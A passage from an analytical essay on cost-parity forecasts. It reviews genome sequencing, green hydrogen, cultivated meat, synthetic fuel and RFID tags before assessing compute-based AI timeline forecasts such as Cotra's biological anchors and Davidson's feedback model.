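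Flatley's forecast of routine newborn sequencing missed by the widest margin. *The Double-Edged Code* (Vuksanaj, 2025) describes BEACONS, a study that will enrol up to 30,000 newborns in as many as ten American states over three years, or about 0.3% of American births in that period. It has $27 million in funding, or $900 per baby if it enrols all 30,000, including $12.6 million from Illumina and the testing company GeneDx. The study will look for 400 to 500 treatable conditions that appear in the first year of life.

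Two other studies are larger. GUARDIAN, also in the United States, planned to enrol 100,000 newborns, and Genomics England, a British government-owned company, planned a programme on a similar scale. Both are still studies of whether to screen newborns this way, a question Flatley expected to be settled years ago.

### Why a low price was not enough

In 2010 the geneticist Elaine Mardis asked whether the $1,000 genome would come with a $100,000 analysis. Clinical bills show that her figure was too high, but she was right that interpretation would cost more than sequencing. A person's genome has about 5 million differences from the reference genome, nearly all harmless. Software ranks the differences by how likely they are to cause disease and compares the patient's symptoms with those of known genetic disorders. Experts then review up to 100 candidates, which can take ten hours.

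Sequencing machines do not shorten that work. Ashley said that interpretation and cloud computing had not fallen in cost nearly as fast as sequencing. Experts now need less time per genome, but their cost has held steady. Some laboratories use artificial intelligence for the final review, which takes about 40 minutes and has no limit on the number of candidates, so the cost of interpretation may yet fall.

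The value of sequencing healthy people is less clear. Flatley expected sequencing at birth to predict conditions such as diabetes and heart disease. Researchers have since found nearly 90,000 links between common genetic variants and common diseases, but most of these variants change a person's risk only slightly.

Genotyping arrays were also a cheaper alternative to sequencing for this purpose. These chips check preselected positions in the genome and can capture most common variants for tens of dollars. By 2018 about 12 million people had bought array tests from genealogy companies, roughly eight times the number whose genomes had been sequenced. Researchers using array data can already identify the 2.5% of people with about four times the usual risk of coronary artery disease, so paying more for a whole genome adds little to this kind of prediction.

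American insurers have been reluctant to pay. Kathryn Phillips, a health economist, told Vuksanaj that payers generally avoid screening the whole population because the cost often outweighs the value. She said that besides the test itself, somebody must pay for further tests, data storage and new interpretations as knowledge improves.

Robert Green, who leads BEACONS, found in earlier studies that 10–20% of healthy children and adults carry a variant that raises their risk of a single-gene disease. If doctors sequenced all 3.7 million babies born in the United States each year and reported every such variant, they would have 370,000–740,000 families to follow up. Sean Tunis, a former chief medical officer of Medicare, the U.S. health insurance programme for older people, argues that even if sequencing were virtually free, false alarms and unnecessary biopsies would still cost money that health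 systems could spend on proven care.

Green also studied the obstacle Flatley had worried about. Many people expected genetic risk information to cause serious distress, but in Green's studies, which included randomised trials, participants generally welcomed the results and used them. Some legal worries remain, because American law bars health insurers and employers from using genetic data, but life and disability insurers can still ask for it.

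Britain offers a rough comparison, because the same machines are sold there. Ledbetter and Ashley both judged it well ahead of the United States in using genomes in medical care. Ashley attributed this partly to the National Health Service, a single payer that can adopt a test everywhere at once, and partly to the people who had championed genomics there.

### The test that pays for itself

Sequencing can remain rare even where the evidence for it is strong. Babies in intensive care often have genetic diseases that doctors cannot identify, and rapid sequencing can return a diagnosis within days. In 44 studies covering about 3,600 critically ill children, sequencing the genome or exome led to a genetic diagnosis for 37% and a change in care for 26%. It also reduced the net cost of care by $14,265 per child tested. About 200,000 children in American intensive care units would probably benefit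 each year, but fewer than 5% get the test.

At that average saving, testing the other 190,000 would save about $2.7 billion a year. The true figure is probably lower, because most of the studies enrolled children whom doctors already suspected of having a genetic disease. In a trial with broader criteria, under which nearly half of the babies in intensive care qualified, the diagnosis rate was only about 20%. The savings estimate also comes from researchers who run a sequencing service.

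Even so, the medical case for rapid sequencing is strong. In a small randomised trial, 31% of infants who had it received a genetic diagnosis within 28 days, compared with 3% of those given standard tests. The researchers stopped the trial early because they no longer had real doubt about which was better.

The obstacles are mostly outside the laboratory. Many insurers do not cover the test, or pay too little for it. Some hospital policies discourage it, and many doctors are unfamiliar with it or do not suspect a genetic disease. Hospitals also have to organise staff around the test, because the steps before sequencing usually take at least 24 hours and a diagnosis helps only if somebody acts on it. Rapid sequencing may therefore be past cost parity for the health system as a whole, but not for a hospital that has to bear the cost itself.

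### Where cheap sequencing did change practice

Cheaper sequencing changed research most. NHGRI's centres produced about 90% of all their sequence data after January 2015, even though the institute's yearly budget for them fell from $199 million in 2002 to $60 million by 2020. The lower cost let them move from sequencing single organisms, such as the chimpanzee and the honeybee, to comparing tens or hundreds of thousands of people to find the causes of common diseases. Researchers also now identify around 530 new links between genes and single-gene diseases each year.

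Whole-genome sequencing has directly benefited patients with unexplained rare diseases. Jacob's clinic in Wisconsin used it to find the cause in 26% of its unexplained cases, compared with a national rate of 5–10% without it. Ashley put the usual success rate at 30–50% by 2022. These patients had often been through years of inconclusive tests, so a genome could be worth buying at several thousand dollars, long before the price fell to $1,000.

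Prenatal testing did not need a $1,000 genome either. A pregnant woman's blood contains fragments of DNA from the placenta, and a sequencing machine can count how many come from each chromosome. A surplus from chromosome 21 suggests Down's syndrome. Researchers demonstrated the method in 2008, when a whole genome cost more than $300,000. Counting fragments takes far less sequencing than reading the whole genome many times over, so the test could become affordable while whole genomes were still too expensive for ordinary patients.

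Cancer specialists also mostly wanted to sequence only part of the genome. In 2014 Illumina was developing tests of about 100 important cancer genes to help doctors choose drugs. Providence, an American hospital group, now offers tumour sequencing at all 52 of its hospitals. These tests spread before the evidence for them was solid. Illumina's own chief medical officer complained in 2014 of "a cacophony that is not serving patients well", because doctors were often choosing drugs on slim evidence.

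## Lines that were never reached, or that did not matter

People still discuss the forecasts for solar panels, battery packs and genome sequencing in large part because all three became far cheaper, so counting only those makes cost-parity forecasting look better than it is. Four less famous forecasts went wrong in different ways. Green hydrogen and cultivated meat stayed expensive. The oil price at which fuel made from coal and shale would break even rose along with the price of oil itself. Radio tags for groceries did fall to about the promised five cents, but grocers kept using barcodes.

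| Technology | Forecast | Threshold price | Outcome | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green hydrogen | 2020: below the line within four years | $2 per kilogram | A little over $3 at best in 2025 | Expensive plants and power, and few committed buyers |
| Cultivated meat | 2018: parity by 2020 | $2.30–4.50 per pound | Roughly $17 in 2023, on a generous estimate | Slow-growing cells, costly nutrients and sterile equipment |
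| Fuel from coal and shale | 1980: 500,000 barrels a day in the U.S. by 1987 | The price of oil | Few plants, and the U.S. programme closed in 1986 | Cost estimates rose with oil, then oil collapsed |
| Radio tags | 2001: a tag cheap enough for ordinary goods | 5 cents | Reached around 2006 for very large orders | Readers, software and the low value of most groceries |

### Green hydrogen at $2 a kilogram

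Refineries and factories use about 100 million tonnes of hydrogen a year. Producers make nearly all of it from fossil fuels and release the carbon dioxide. Hydrogen made this way from natural gas is called grey hydrogen. Green hydrogen comes from electrolysers running on renewable power.

Greentech Media's *Coalition aims for 25 GW of green hydrogen by 2026* traces the $2 line to a January 2020 report by the Hydrogen Council, an industry group. In December 2020 seven companies, including the Saudi developer ACWA Power and the Danish wind company Ørsted, adopted it as their target and planned 25 gigawatts of projects by 2026. Their announcement, RMI's *World's green hydrogen leaders unite to drive 50-fold scale-up in six years* (2020), described $2 as a potential tipping point for steel, fertiliser, power and shipping. ACWA's chief executive thought the industry could get below $2 "within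 four years". The International Renewable Energy Agency, IRENA (2021), gave a timeline of a decade. The U.S. government aimed for $2 by 2026 and $1 by 2031, according to the consultancy RBN Energy.

None of the early dates was met. The IEA's *Global Hydrogen Review* (2026) puts the 2025 cost between just over $3 and well above $10, and only China can reach the low end. In January 2025 electrolysis still cost five to seven times the American $1 target, according to the US Department of Energy's *Clean Hydrogen* (2025). The world had just over 4 gigawatts of electrolysers at the end of 2025, with about 2.5 gigawatts more under construction for 2026. Together, these are roughly a quarter of the capacity the seven companies had planned.

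BloombergNEF's forecasts of the cost of green hydrogen fell and then rose. Its *'Hydrogen Economy' Offers Promising Path to Decarbonization* (2020) put the delivered cost in China, India and Western Europe at about $2 in 2030 and $1 in 2050. A year later the firm cut its estimates by 13% for 2030 and 17% for 2050 because it expected cheaper solar power (pv magazine, *Solar PV driving green hydrogen to undercut gas, says BloombergNEF*, 2021). In 2023 it expected new green plants to undercut existing grey ones in Brazil, China, India, Spain and Sweden from 2030 (Schelling, *Green Hydrogen to Undercut Gray Sibling by End of Decade*). In December 2024 it more than tripled its estimate for 2050, to between $1.60 and $5.09, and expected parity only in China and India, by 2040. Bloomberg's *Green Hydrogen Prices Will Remain Stubbornly High for Decades* (2024) attributes the increase to higher expected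 electrolyser costs.

A rough calculation shows how demanding the targets were. An electrolyser uses about 50 kilowatt-hours to make a kilogram of hydrogen. The cheapest solar power in the IEA's 2025 figures cost 2.3 cents per kilowatt-hour, so electricity alone cost $1.15 per kilogram, more than the American target. If the owner pays 8% interest over 20 years and the plant runs for 30% of the hours in a year, equipment and construction add about $4.30 per kilogram at the IEA's figure of $2,200 per kilowatt for a complete plant outside China. At the Chinese figure of $820 per kilowatt, they add about $1.60.

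Forecasters who expected electrolysers to get cheaper as solar panels did were right about the stack, the factory-made core of the machine. Chinese makers can build more than 35 gigawatts of electrolysers a year but had orders for 4.7 in 2025, and they were offering stacks for less than $80 per kilowatt, about a quarter of the price elsewhere. But the stack is only a tenth of the cost of a complete Chinese plant, so a free one would save about 15 cents per kilogram of hydrogen. Supporting equipment and construction make up most of the capital cost, and *The structure of technological learning* explains that lessons from building them may not carry over from one country to another.

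In BloombergNEF's defense, its 2020 forecast was conditional. The company called for about $150 billion of subsidies over the decade and warned that industry would not switch automatically. The IEA blames slow deployment, limited growth in scale and the inflation of 2022–23. But a forecast that costs will fall once enough people buy is of little use unless it also includes a prediction of who will buy while costs are high.

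Odenweller and Ueckerdt (2025), in *The green hydrogen ambition and implementation gap*, followed 190 green hydrogen projects announced for 2023. Of the 4.3 gigawatts announced by 2021, 0.3 gigawatts (7%) was running on time, compared with 6% of the capacity announced by 2022. Projects without a final investment decision almost never opened on schedule, and most of those with one were late too. The researchers blame rising equipment and financing costs, slow policy and a lack of customers willing to sign contracts. They add that companies may announce projects to attract attention or subsidies. In their central estimate, green hydrogen does not become competitive before 2050 without a carbon price, but it matches grey hydrogen in 2034 if the carbon price is high enough to meet the European Union's climate targets.

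The $2 line was also too high for most uses. The IEA's *Cost acceptability* estimates the most that each kind of user could pay for low-emissions hydrogen without making its product more expensive. Without policy support, that price is below $2 in most industries and regions. For steel it is negative, meaning that someone would have to pay steelmakers to take the hydrogen. BloombergNEF calculated in 2020 that even with hydrogen at $1, steelmakers would need a carbon price of $50 a tonne to switch from coal by 2050.

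In 2022, after Russia invaded Ukraine, making hydrogen from natural gas in Europe cost more than $9 per kilogram on average and close to $16 at the peak. A year later, BloombergNEF estimated that green hydrogen cost $4.50 to $12, so the better sites were probably at parity. No boom followed, and European projects due in 2023 did worse than the world average. The test is imperfect, because the crisis also raised electricity prices and plants take years to build. But the IEA argues convincingly that investors look at expected prices over the life of a plant, and they did not expect hydrogen from gas to stay that expensive.

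Developers have since scaled back their plans. Projects announced for 2030 totaled 49 million tonnes a year in the IEA's 2024 count and 37 million in 2025, according to Modern Power Systems, and 27 million in 2026. Only 4.3 million tonnes of the 2026 total has firm financial backing. The forecasts for 2030 cannot be judged yet, and one may still prove right. The IEA expects parts of northern China to make green hydrogen for less than $2 by then.

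### Cultivated meat by 2020

Companies make cultivated meat by growing animal cells in tanks. In 2013 the Dutch scientist Mark Post presented the first cultivated beef burger, which cost about $325,000. According to Pork Business' *Will Lab-Meat Get Cheap Enough to Buy?*, the cost had dropped to less than $12 by 2015. That is hard to believe, because in 2016 the American start-up Memphis Meats made a meatball at $40,000 per kilogram. Animal Charity Evaluators' *When will there be cost-competitive cultured animal products* (2022) offers a likely explanation. Days after the 2013 tasting, Post said that existing technology could make the meat for $70 per kilogram, apparently meaning in mass production, which is $10.50 for a 150-gram burger. Journalists probably reported this projection as a cost already achieved.

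In 2018 an Israeli company, Future Meat Technologies, forecast that it would cut the cost of its lab-grown meat from about $363 a pound to between $2.30 and $4.50 by 2020, according to LIVEKINDLY's *Clean Meat Could Achieve Price Parity With Traditional Meat By 2020*. Even reaching $4.50 required the cost to fall by 89% a year for two years. The price of sequencing, the fastest-falling in this record, fell by about 57% a year. Quartz's *In four years the price of lab-grown meat has fallen by 96%* nevertheless described a consensus that shoppers would find the meat affordable around 2020.

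The cost trend at Memphis Meats implied a later date. Food Business News reported that the company's costs had fallen from $18,000 to $3,800 a pound in a year and a half. At that pace, it would have needed more than six further years to reach $5 a pound, which Food Dive later said the company hoped to beat. There was little reason to expect the pace to last, because the first cuts came from no longer growing meat by hand in a laboratory and were a poor guide to the cost of feeding the cells in a factory.

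Humbird (2021), in *Scale-up economics for cultured meat*, estimated the cost of cultured meat from engineering knowledge of fermentation and drug manufacture. Animal cells grow much more slowly than yeast or bacteria, so each tank produces less. They also use nutrients inefficiently and slow down as their waste builds up. Stirring supplies oxygen but can tear the cells apart, which limits the tank's size and cell density. A single microbe can outgrow the cells, so the whole factory has to be sterile. Rethink Priorities' comparison of cost studies, *Cultured meat*, concludes that an industry making 100,000 tonnes a year would have to solve several very hard problems to reach $25 per kilogram, roughly the price of the more expensive plant-based meats. Humbird judged that displacing ordinary meat would require both more efficient cells and cheap nutrients from plants, and that even these would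 not be enough.

The consultancy CE Delft, however, argued in the same year that the necessary cost cuts were feasible and could support a large industry by 2030, according to Rethink Priorities' *Cultured meat*. The Good Food Institute's *Preliminary review of technical assumptions within the Humbird analysis* pointed to early data from a feed company suggesting that cells grow as well on food-grade amino acids as on pharmaceutical-grade ones. The institute promotes alternatives to meat, and the data came from a supplier, but the point is reasonable. It weakens Humbird's estimate of nutrient costs more than his argument about tanks.

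The forecast date has since slipped by ten years, to 2030. Genetic Literacy Project's *Lab-grown meat could cost the same as animal meat by 2030* (2023) reports that producers had cut their costs by 99%, to roughly $17 a pound. Those two figures are inconsistent, because the 2013 burger works out at nearly $1 million a pound, and a 99% cut from that would leave almost $10,000. Even $17 a pound is $37 per kilogram, well above Humbird's $25. In the spring of 2026 researchers were still organising The Unjournal's *Workshop* to identify the main uncertainties about cost. The forecast of parity by 2020 is at least six years late, and parity may never arrive. Matching the price of beef might not be enough anyway, since most people still chose beef when researchers offered plant-based burgers at the same price.

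### Oil from coal and shale

Engineers have known for a century how to make liquid fuel from coal and how to extract oil from shale by heating the rock. In the winter of 1973–74 the price of crude oil rose from about $3 to about $12 a barrel, and both methods looked close to competitive. Crude reached about $35 in 1981, but the estimated break-even price of synthetic fuel rose with it and stayed a little higher.

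An oil shock also raises the cost of synthetic oil, because a shale plant needs steel, construction workers, mining equipment and a great deal of energy, all of which become more expensive. Suppose synthetic oil costs $18 a barrel plus 40 cents for every dollar on the price of crude. Each extra dollar on the price of crude then closes only 60 cents of the gap, so the plants break even when crude reaches 18 / (1 − 0.4), or $30. With crude at $12, synthetic oil costs $22.80, and a forecaster who treated that cost as fixed would predict that the plants will break even when crude reaches about $23. With crude at $23, however, synthetic oil costs $27.20.

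The original estimates were also too low. Merrow, Phillips and Myers (1981) examined 44 chemical and energy plants, many the first of their kind, in *Understanding Cost Growth and Performance Shortfalls in Pioneer Process Plants*, a RAND study for the U.S. Department of Energy. They found that developers had routinely underestimated what the plants would cost. Three things explained most of the error: how much of the technology was new, how little planners had settled about the site and design when they made the estimate, and how complex the plant was. Plants that handled solids, as coal and shale plants must, also tended to fall short of their planned output.

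The findings imply that a break-even price rises as a project moves from plan to construction, regardless of the price of oil. If the $18 in the example doubles as engineers finish the design, the break-even price rises from $30 to $60. Nuclear power costs rose in a similar way, but synthetic fuel plants also faced a changing oil price.

In 1980 Congress set up the Synthetic Fuels Corporation to support the industry, with goals of 500,000 barrels a day by 1987 and 2 million by 1992. Exxon abandoned its large Colony shale project in Colorado in May 1982 as the expected cost climbed. Crude fell below $15 a barrel in 1986, and the corporation closed the same year. A plant in North Dakota began making gas from coal in 1984, but its owners defaulted on a federally guaranteed loan a year later. South Africa built large coal-to-oil plants in the same period because it feared an embargo, so cost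 parity did not matter to it.

Synthetic jet fuel made with green hydrogen is now even further from cost parity. The IEA estimates that the cheapest cost about $510 a barrel in 2025, when ordinary jet fuel cost $80–110, and expects it to cost $360 by 2030. Oil and gas prices jumped again in 2026 because of the war in the Middle East, but the 1986 oil price collapse gives investors good reason not to treat a price spike as parity.

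### The five-cent tag

A radio-frequency identification (RFID) tag is a chip with an antenna that responds to a reader's signal. Unlike a barcode, it works from a distance and without a line of sight, so a shop could count a whole pallet at once. Tags cost far too much for ordinary goods in 2001, when Sanjay Sarma, a co-founder of the Auto-ID Center at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described in *Towards the 5¢ Tag* how smaller chips and cheaper assembly could lower the price. Five cents became the industry's threshold. In 2003 Walmart told its hundred largest suppliers to tag pallets and cases from January 2005.

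The price of RFID tags fell roughly as hoped. In 2005 Alien Technology charged just under 13 cents a tag for orders of a million, and in 2006 a smaller firm, SmartCode, offered tags at five cents to customers who bought 100 million. Yet Walmart's programme faded within a few years, and supermarkets still scan barcodes.

The five-cent threshold left out most of what a user had to pay. Suppliers also needed readers, software and staff to attach the tags, while much of the benefit went to the retailer. Liquids and metal, both common in supermarkets, interfere with the signal. No single threshold could suit all products, because the affordable price of a tag depends on the value of the goods. A grocer who earns two cents on a $1 can of soup cannot put a five-cent tag on it, but on a $40 pair of jeans the same tag costs about an eighth of 1% of the price.

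Tags on individual items took hold in clothing. A clothes shop stocks the same garment in many sizes and colours and loses sales when the right one is in the back room, so a quick and accurate count is valuable. Walmart itself started again in 2010 with jeans. Other uses had never depended on a five-cent tag. Motorists, office workers and libraries were already using radio tags that cost far more, because each one did its job thousands of times or protected something valuable. Manufacturers now ship more than 50 billion tag chips a year. Judged by total sales, the forecast was a late success, but the use that inspired it, a tag on every grocery item, has not happened.

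### The forecasts nobody has counted

Nobody appears to have listed cost-parity forecasts before the outcomes were known and then tracked them all to the end. This affects every accuracy figure in the field. Suppose forecasters make 100 predictions and 40 come true. If people remember 90% of the successes and 20% of the failures, a later researcher will find 36 successes and 12 failures, and will report a success rate of 75% instead of 40%.

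The hydrogen data show the effect with real projects. Odenweller and Ueckerdt had copies of the same project database from 2021, 2022 and 2023. By the 2023 copy, developers had quietly postponed or dropped many projects, and only about 1 gigawatt was still listed for that year. Of the capacity on that list, 30% arrived on time, compared with 7% of the capacity on the 2021 list. A researcher who had only the 2023 copy would have overstated the developers' reliability fourfold.

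Animal Charity Evaluators did something similar for cultivated meat on a very small scale, in a table of forecasts from 2016 and 2017, before the results could be known. Memphis Meats expected to have products on sale by the start of 2022, but American diners first bought its chicken in 2023. Post expected most companies to be selling small quantities by 2020–2021 and a price acceptable to the general public by 2023–2025. Both forecasts were too early. His colleague Peter Verstrate said it would take at least five to ten years to make the process cost-effective, and so far he has been right. Four forecasts prove little, but the most cautious one, of a kind that headlines leave out, has been the most accurate.

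The trend models need a correction too, because Farmer and Lafond tested them only on technologies whose costs were falling. Roughly four in five technologies in their original sample met that condition. If a model gives a 90% chance that a price will cross a line within ten years, and there is a four in five chance that the price is on a falling trend, the combined chance is about 72%. Four in five is probably too high for a product like cultivated meat, which has no factory record.

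Selection can also make forecasts look less accurate than they are. Critics collect embarrassing forecasts, as they have with the IEA's record on solar power, and the four cases here were included because something went wrong with them. Three of the four missed their price, while all three of the famous technologies eventually reached theirs, at least in real terms. Neither fraction is an estimate of how often such forecasts succeed, and nor is the combined figure of four out of seven.

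## Forecasts of powerful AI from the price of compute

The thresholds for solar panels, battery packs and genomes mostly came from things people could already buy, such as grid electricity or a petrol car. Nobody could buy a machine with the general abilities of a person, so forecasters had to build a threshold out of computation. The forecast date is the first year, t, in which the largest budget buys enough of it:

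B(t) × P(t) × A(t) ≥ R

R is the requirement in FLOPs, or arithmetic operations, using the algorithms known when the forecaster made the estimate. B is the most anyone will spend, and P is compute price-performance, the number of FLOPs a dollar buys. A is algorithmic progress, the factor by which better methods have since cut the FLOPs needed. The left-hand side is effective compute. If it is now C and grows g-fold a year, the machine is log(R/C) / log(g) years away. This is the crossing-date formula from the backtests without the random shocks.

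An AI forecaster has to predict the price of compute, how much somebody will spend on it, and how quickly the amount needed for powerful AI will shrink, whereas a battery forecaster had to predict only one price.

### A brain for $1,000

The roboticist Hans Moravec made an early forecast of this kind in *Mind Children* (1988). He compared the retina with computer programs that did similar work, then scaled the result up to estimate that the whole brain performs 10¹³ operations per second. In *The Age of Spiritual Machines* (1999), Ray Kurzweil instead multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per connection per second, which gave 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second.

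| Forecast | Price claim | Outcome | Mark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | $10 million buys 10¹³ operations per second before 2010 | Virginia Tech built such a machine for about $5 million in 2003 | Early |
| Moravec, 1988 | $1,000 buys the same by 2030 | A $699 graphics card did so in 2017 | Early |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | $1,000 buys 2 × 10¹⁶ by about 2020 | A $999 graphics card from 2025 manages about 5.6 × 10¹³ | Late |

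Nvidia's RTX 5080, the 2025 card, is a fair guide to what $1,000 buys in 2026, and it is about 360 times too slow for Kurzweil's line. If price-performance improves by 35–60% a year, the range of recent estimates, $1,000 will buy enough computing power to reach the line between about 2037 and 2045. The gap is smaller after adjusting for inflation, because $1,000 in 1999 is worth nearly $2,000 now. It is also smaller if AI programs use lower-precision numbers, on which the card performs about 1.8 × 10¹⁵ operations per second.

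Moravec was much better on price, but human-level AI did not arrive when the hardware did. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) gives his original date for it as 2010, which he changed to 2040 in 1999. Kurzweil's date, the late 2020s, has not yet come. Radio tags similarly reached the forecast price of five cents, but the use that inspired the forecast did not follow. A computer as fast as a brain still has to be trained, and training takes far more computation than running the trained system. OpenAI's GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, needed about 10²³ FLOPs of training, which would take the $999 card about 57 years.

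The two forecasters' estimates of the brain's computing power also differed by a factor of 2,000. If the price of compute halves every two and a half years, that difference alone shifts the forecast date by about 27 years.

### Cotra's anchors

In 2020 the foundation Open Philanthropy, a large funder of work on AI safety, asked its researcher Ajeya Cotra when transformative AI might arrive. She defined transformative AI as AI with an impact at least as profound as the Industrial Revolution's. Scott Alexander notes in *Biological Anchors* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022) that her report ran to 169 pages and was likely to affect millions of dollars in funding.

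Cotra used several comparisons to biology, which she called anchors, to estimate how much compute it would take to train such a model. Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, summarizes her report. The lifetime anchor counts the brain's computation from birth to age 32. The evolution anchor counts all the computation done by nervous systems since the first neurons. To estimate that total, Cotra assumed that about 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time, each computing about as fast as a nematode worm.

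Three more anchors assume a neural network that does as much computation as the brain per second of experience. The computation needed to train it depends on the horizon, the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the network helped. A short horizon runs from one second to about 17 minutes, a medium one from there to about 12 days, and a long one from there up to 32 years. The genome anchor assumes the same computation per second of experience, but only as many adjustable parameters as the human genome has bytes.

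| Anchor | Median requirement (FLOPs) | Weight | Requirement halves every | Affordable around |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | 10²⁸ | 5% | 3.5 years | 2029 |
| Short horizon | 10³² | 15% | 3 years | 2040 |
| Genome | 10³³ | 10% | 3 years | 2042 |
| Medium horizon | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% | 2 years | 2045 |
| Long horizon | 10³⁷ | 20% | 2 years | 2055 |
| Evolution | 10⁴¹ | 10% | 2 years | 2078 |

Cotra assigned the remaining 10% probability to every anchor being far too low. The final column is calculated from her other assumptions. She expected a dollar to buy 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs in 2025, with that number doubling every two and a half years. The most expensive training run would cost $1 billion in 2025, and the cost would double every two years until it reached 1% of the largest economy's output. Algorithmic progress would end after a 100-fold gain for the lifetime anchor and a 100,000-fold gain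 for the evolution anchor.

By 2045 a dollar buys about 10²⁰ FLOPs, so the largest project, spending 1% of American output (about $440 billion), can afford 4.5 × 10³¹ FLOPs. By then, better algorithms have cut the requirement for the medium-horizon anchor a thousandfold, the most Cotra allowed for it, to 3 × 10³¹ FLOPs, which the project can just afford.

With all the anchors combined, Cotra's model gave an 8% chance that transformative AI would be affordable by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which she rounded to 2050. When she released the work in the post *Draft report on AI timelines*, she warned that its numbers were "very much in flux". *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* points out that she had spent most of her time on the compute requirement and relatively little on prices, spending and algorithms.

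### How the inputs turned out

The amount of compute needed for powerful AI is still disputed, but the other inputs can be measured. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* compares Cotra's forecasts of these inputs with those of about 30 superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. In a 2022 tournament, the superforecasters answered questions close enough to Cotra's inputs that their answers could go into her model.

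| Input | Cotra, 2020 | Superforecasters, 2022 | Later estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLOPs per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷ in 2025 | 7 × 10¹⁷ in 2024 | About 4 × 10¹⁸ by 2023 |
| Compute price halves every | 2.5 years | 4.1 years | 1.5–2.3 years |
| Largest training run | $1 billion by 2025 | $35 million by 2024 | About $50 million in 2022 and $400 million in early 2025 |
| Spending doubles every | 2 years after 2025 | 8.4 years | Less than a year so far |
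| Requirement halves every | 2–3.5 years | 1.6 years, for image recognition only | About 0.6 years |

Cotra's spending forecast was her boldest and one of her most accurate. The largest training run of early 2025 cost less than half what she had expected, but at recent growth rates she was off by only about a year. The superforecasters had two more years of evidence and did far worse. In the year they made their forecasts, OpenAI was already training GPT-4 at a cost above their figure for 2024. Many of them had started from current costs and applied a modest multiplier. The International Energy Agency made a similar mistake when it kept forecasting a flat market for solar panels. With the superforecasters' inputs, Cotra's model gives a median date of about 2090 for powerful AI.

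Cotra got the trend in the price of compute nearly right but overestimated its level by a factor of ten. She corrected the level in 2022, for reasons that Hadshar lists. Newer chips were two to three times as powerful as the one she had used. Large companies paid a half to a third of the rental price in her estimate, and they kept their chips busy about half the time rather than the third she had assumed. Together, these differences multiply to a factor of about nine. Genome forecasters had the same problem because the price on the machine differed from the cost per genome in a busy laboratory.

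Cotra's serious error was in her forecast of algorithmic progress. She relied mainly on one study, by Hernandez and Brown (2020), which retrained six image-recognition models dating from 2012 to 2019. The newest needed 44 times fewer FLOPs than the oldest to reach the same accuracy, so the requirement halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed a slower rate, a halving every two to three and a half years, because she thought a broadly capable model would be harder to improve than performance on a narrow, well-defined test, to which researchers can tune their methods directly.

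Alexander revisited the forecast six years later in Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026). He used John Crox's 2025 comparison of measured trends with the assumptions of Cotra and a successor, Tom Davidson. They had assumed algorithmic gains of about 30% a year, but the measured rate was about 200%. Later research has found that progress looks slow on easy tasks, where researchers have already found most of the savings, and much faster on hard ones. Image recognition was an easy task, so Cotra had adjusted in the wrong direction.

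Cotra and Davidson expected effective compute to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Physical compute alone happened to grow 3.6-fold. On a logarithmic scale, about three-quarters of the gap came from algorithms improving faster than forecast. The rest came from physical compute growing faster than forecast, partly because companies ran training for longer, which neither forecaster had included.

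Like the energy planners who assumed that solar and battery costs would flatten, Cotra was cautious about a trend that had not yet slowed.

### What a wrong growth rate does to the date

Training GPT-3 took about 10²³ FLOPs, and the middle of Cotra's distribution is near 10³⁵, so the gap in 2020 was about 12 orders of magnitude. The wait in years is 12 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth factor in effective compute.

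| Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap | Date, counting from 2020 | Cost of one order of magnitude of error in the requirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.4-fold | 31 | 2051 | 2.6 years |
| 3.6-fold | 21.6 | 2042 | 1.8 years |
| 10.7-fold | 11.7 | 2032 | 1.0 year |

The table includes the first row because Cotra expected growth to slow after 2025. Her assumptions for the later years (prices 1.32-fold, spending 1.41-fold, algorithms about 1.3-fold) multiply to about 2.4-fold, which almost reproduces her median.

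An error in a level shifts a forecast by a fixed number of years. Cotra's tenfold mistake about the price of compute shifted hers by less than two years at 3.6-fold growth. An error in a growth rate has a larger effect the longer the forecast runs, so getting algorithms wrong shifted it by a decade or more. If she had used the image-recognition trend without slowing it down, the growth in the 3.6-fold row would have been about 4.7-fold and the wait 18 years. This would have removed less than four of the ten years of difference between the last two rows.

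Faster growth also makes the forecast date depend less on the compute requirement. If effective compute grew a steady 10.7-fold a year from 2020, it would reach the medians of all six anchors between 2025 and 2037, instead of between 2029 and 2078. Price thresholds were likewise easier to date for genome sequencing than for aluminium, because a price that falls quickly soon passes any threshold within reach. But the earlier dates for AI assume that growth stays fast, and it can't stay this fast indefinitely.

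The main errors were Cotra's price level, her estimate of algorithmic progress and her neglect of longer training runs, and each made AI look further away than it was. The energy forecasts that Meng and colleagues compared also erred mostly in one direction. Adding more inputs to a forecast does not cancel out errors that share a cause.

### Davidson's feedback loop

Cotra's model assumed that AI does not affect its own rate of progress. Davidson, who also worked at Open Philanthropy, built a model in 2023 in which AI speeds up its own development. As AI automates part of the work of designing chips and algorithms, both improve faster, and investors spend more as they notice. Adoption theory includes a similar feedback loop, in which purchases can lower a product's price and the lower price leads to more purchases.

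The key parameter is the effective FLOP gap, the ratio between the compute needed to automate every task and the compute needed to automate the easiest 20% of tasks, weighted by economic value. Davidson's central estimate was four orders of magnitude. Crossing that gap would take ten years at 2.5-fold annual growth, the rate Crox found in his original settings, but about three years with the feedback. According to Astral Codex Ten, Davidson expected significantly superhuman AI within a year after that. Including the feedback moved the median date for full automation from 2053 to 2043. The online version of his model gave about 2040.

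Crox updated that version in 2025. Putting in measured growth rates moved the date from 2040 to late 2034. Lowering the compute requirement from 10³⁶ to 2 × 10³² FLOPs would have moved it to 2032 by itself. With both changes, the model gave late 2028, and Crox settled on around 2030 after allowing for slower spending growth and other uncertainties. Alexander overstates the effect of the growth rates by reporting that putting them in gives a date of about 2030, and concludes that correcting two inputs would have made the original forecast look prescient.

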